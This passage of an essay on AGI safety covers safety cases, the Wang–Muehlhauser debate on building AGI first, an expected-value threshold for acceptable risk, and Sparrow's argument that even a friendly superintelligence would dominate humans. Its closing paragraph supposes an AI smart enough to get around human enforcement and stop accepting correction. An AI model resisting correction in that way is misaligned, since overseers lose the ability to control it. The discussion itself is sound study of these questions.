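The company still makes these decisions itself, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A developer with billions of dollars at stake has a reason to find its own argument convincing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the September proposal would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would be far better than existing practice. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, OpenAI then called for common rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before building AI above agreed levels of ability. OpenAI did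 not specify where the first level should be or how a developer could meet the requirement.

Developers can build a safety case alongside the other aims, and it can include an estimate of risk, a test of teachability, or a proof of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Its main advantage is that it makes developers write down what they are relying on, so that other people can find out which part is wrong.

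### Whether to build first

All these methods would work better if researchers understood AGI, and Pei Wang thinks they can understand it only by building it. He told Muehlhauser that nobody can work out how to educate a system without knowing how it works, and that researchers will learn most of this from "baby AGIs", much as many parents learn from their children. He also thought that nobody had enough evidence to ask others to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks would do at least as much damage as risky research.

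Muehlhauser wanted to speed up research on safety and slow down research on capabilities. To find out whether Wang's principle that all related research improves safety had exceptions, he asked whether Wang would also favour making a deadly strain of bird flu even more dangerous. He did not mean that AGI research was broadly similar. He also thought that much safety research, such as working out what people want and how a machine might learn it, could begin without an AGI.

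One reader of their dialogue drew a different conclusion from Wang's argument. The reader thought that if nobody can make an AGI safe, that may be a reason not to fund AI safety, but it is hardly a reason to fund building AGI, and going ahead would be deeply irresponsible.

The three positions depend on different premises about how bad a failure could be. Wang's position requires early failures to be small enough that people can survive and learn from them. Muehlhauser's requires a serious chance that an early failure would be irreversible and fatal, leaving no chance to learn from it. The position that AGI should not be built at all requires the possible loss to be so great that no achievable reduction in risk would justify building it.

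A simple calculation shows how much this last premise matters. Suppose an AGI would bring a benefit B if it succeeded and a loss L if it failed, and p is the probability of failure. Building it has a positive expected value only if

p < B / (B + L)

If the possible loss from building AGI is nine times the possible benefit, the probability of the loss must be below 10% for the risk to be acceptable. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the probability must be below about one in a million. If we treat human extinction as infinitely worse than any benefit, no risk above zero is acceptable. Without a premise like that, the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply that nobody should build AGI. Regulators approve new drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks, even though nobody can guarantee that a drug is safe for every patient.

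Current AI gives each side some support. Tice and colleagues learned much about upbringing by training small models that could do little harm, an approach close to Wang's proposal. But lessons from a small model may not apply to a powerful one, and even testing can harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation showed. Wang's approach is reasonable as long as researchers can tell which systems are still too immature to be dangerous, but they may learn that a system has passed that stage only after it has caused harm.

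Refusing to build AGI would help only if others refused too. Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that a ban was unlikely to work because governments would struggle to define what they were banning, a secret AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test, and countries that ignored the ban would gain an advantage. A failed ban might leave the work to those who cared least about safety. Goertzel and Pitt recommended starting serious work on AGI early, while slower computers and poorer tools would keep progress gradual and give ethical research time to keep up.

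They wrote that AGI research was then in no danger of outpacing ethical theory. That is out of date, since OpenAI had to stop training in 2026 to let its safeguards catch up. Its pauses show that a developer can slow down voluntarily, at least for a few weeks. Those who oppose building AGI need all developers to slow down together for years, and the pauses do not show that this is possible.

### Dependence on a friendly superintelligence

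Sparrow thinks that we should not want a superintelligence even if the research succeeded completely and it really was friendly. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever does. For example, a woman whose husband could legally stop her from working, but is too kind to do it, still works only because he allows it, and she may take care to keep him in a good mood. Humans under a friendly superintelligence would be in the same position.

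Sparrow argues that such an AI would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only in our interest. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge its decisions and, if the challenge fails, remove it. An AI that only carried out what humans had decided after discussion would still fail this condition, because it would be following our decisions by choice, and by assumption we could not stop it if it changed its mind.

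The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to want to harm us. He admits that this case strains our intuitions about freedom, but he maintains that we would still be unfree, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm us. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests. Sparrow therefore thinks we should reconsider whether to do any research that might lead to superintelligence.

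One can object that everyone already depends on the restraint of others. A democratic country's army could overthrow the government, and most citizens could do little to stop it. Sparrow could answer that many soldiers would have to agree to this, and some would refuse to fire on their neighbours. This reply suggests dividing power among several AIs, as Goertzel and Pitt propose, but humans would then depend on the AIs continuing to disagree about whether to dominate them.

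Another possible reply is that the benefits are worth the loss of freedom. A patient with a fatal disease might gladly live at the mercy of a machine that could cure her. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. But the patient can choose only for herself, and a superintelligence would also have power over people who had refused and people not yet born.

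A teachable AI comes closer to meeting his demand, because people could challenge and change what it does. But it would have to accept correction even when it disagreed, and people would need a way to enforce this that the AI could not remove. If it became intelligent enough to get around any enforcement, people could keep teaching it only as long as it was willing to learn.
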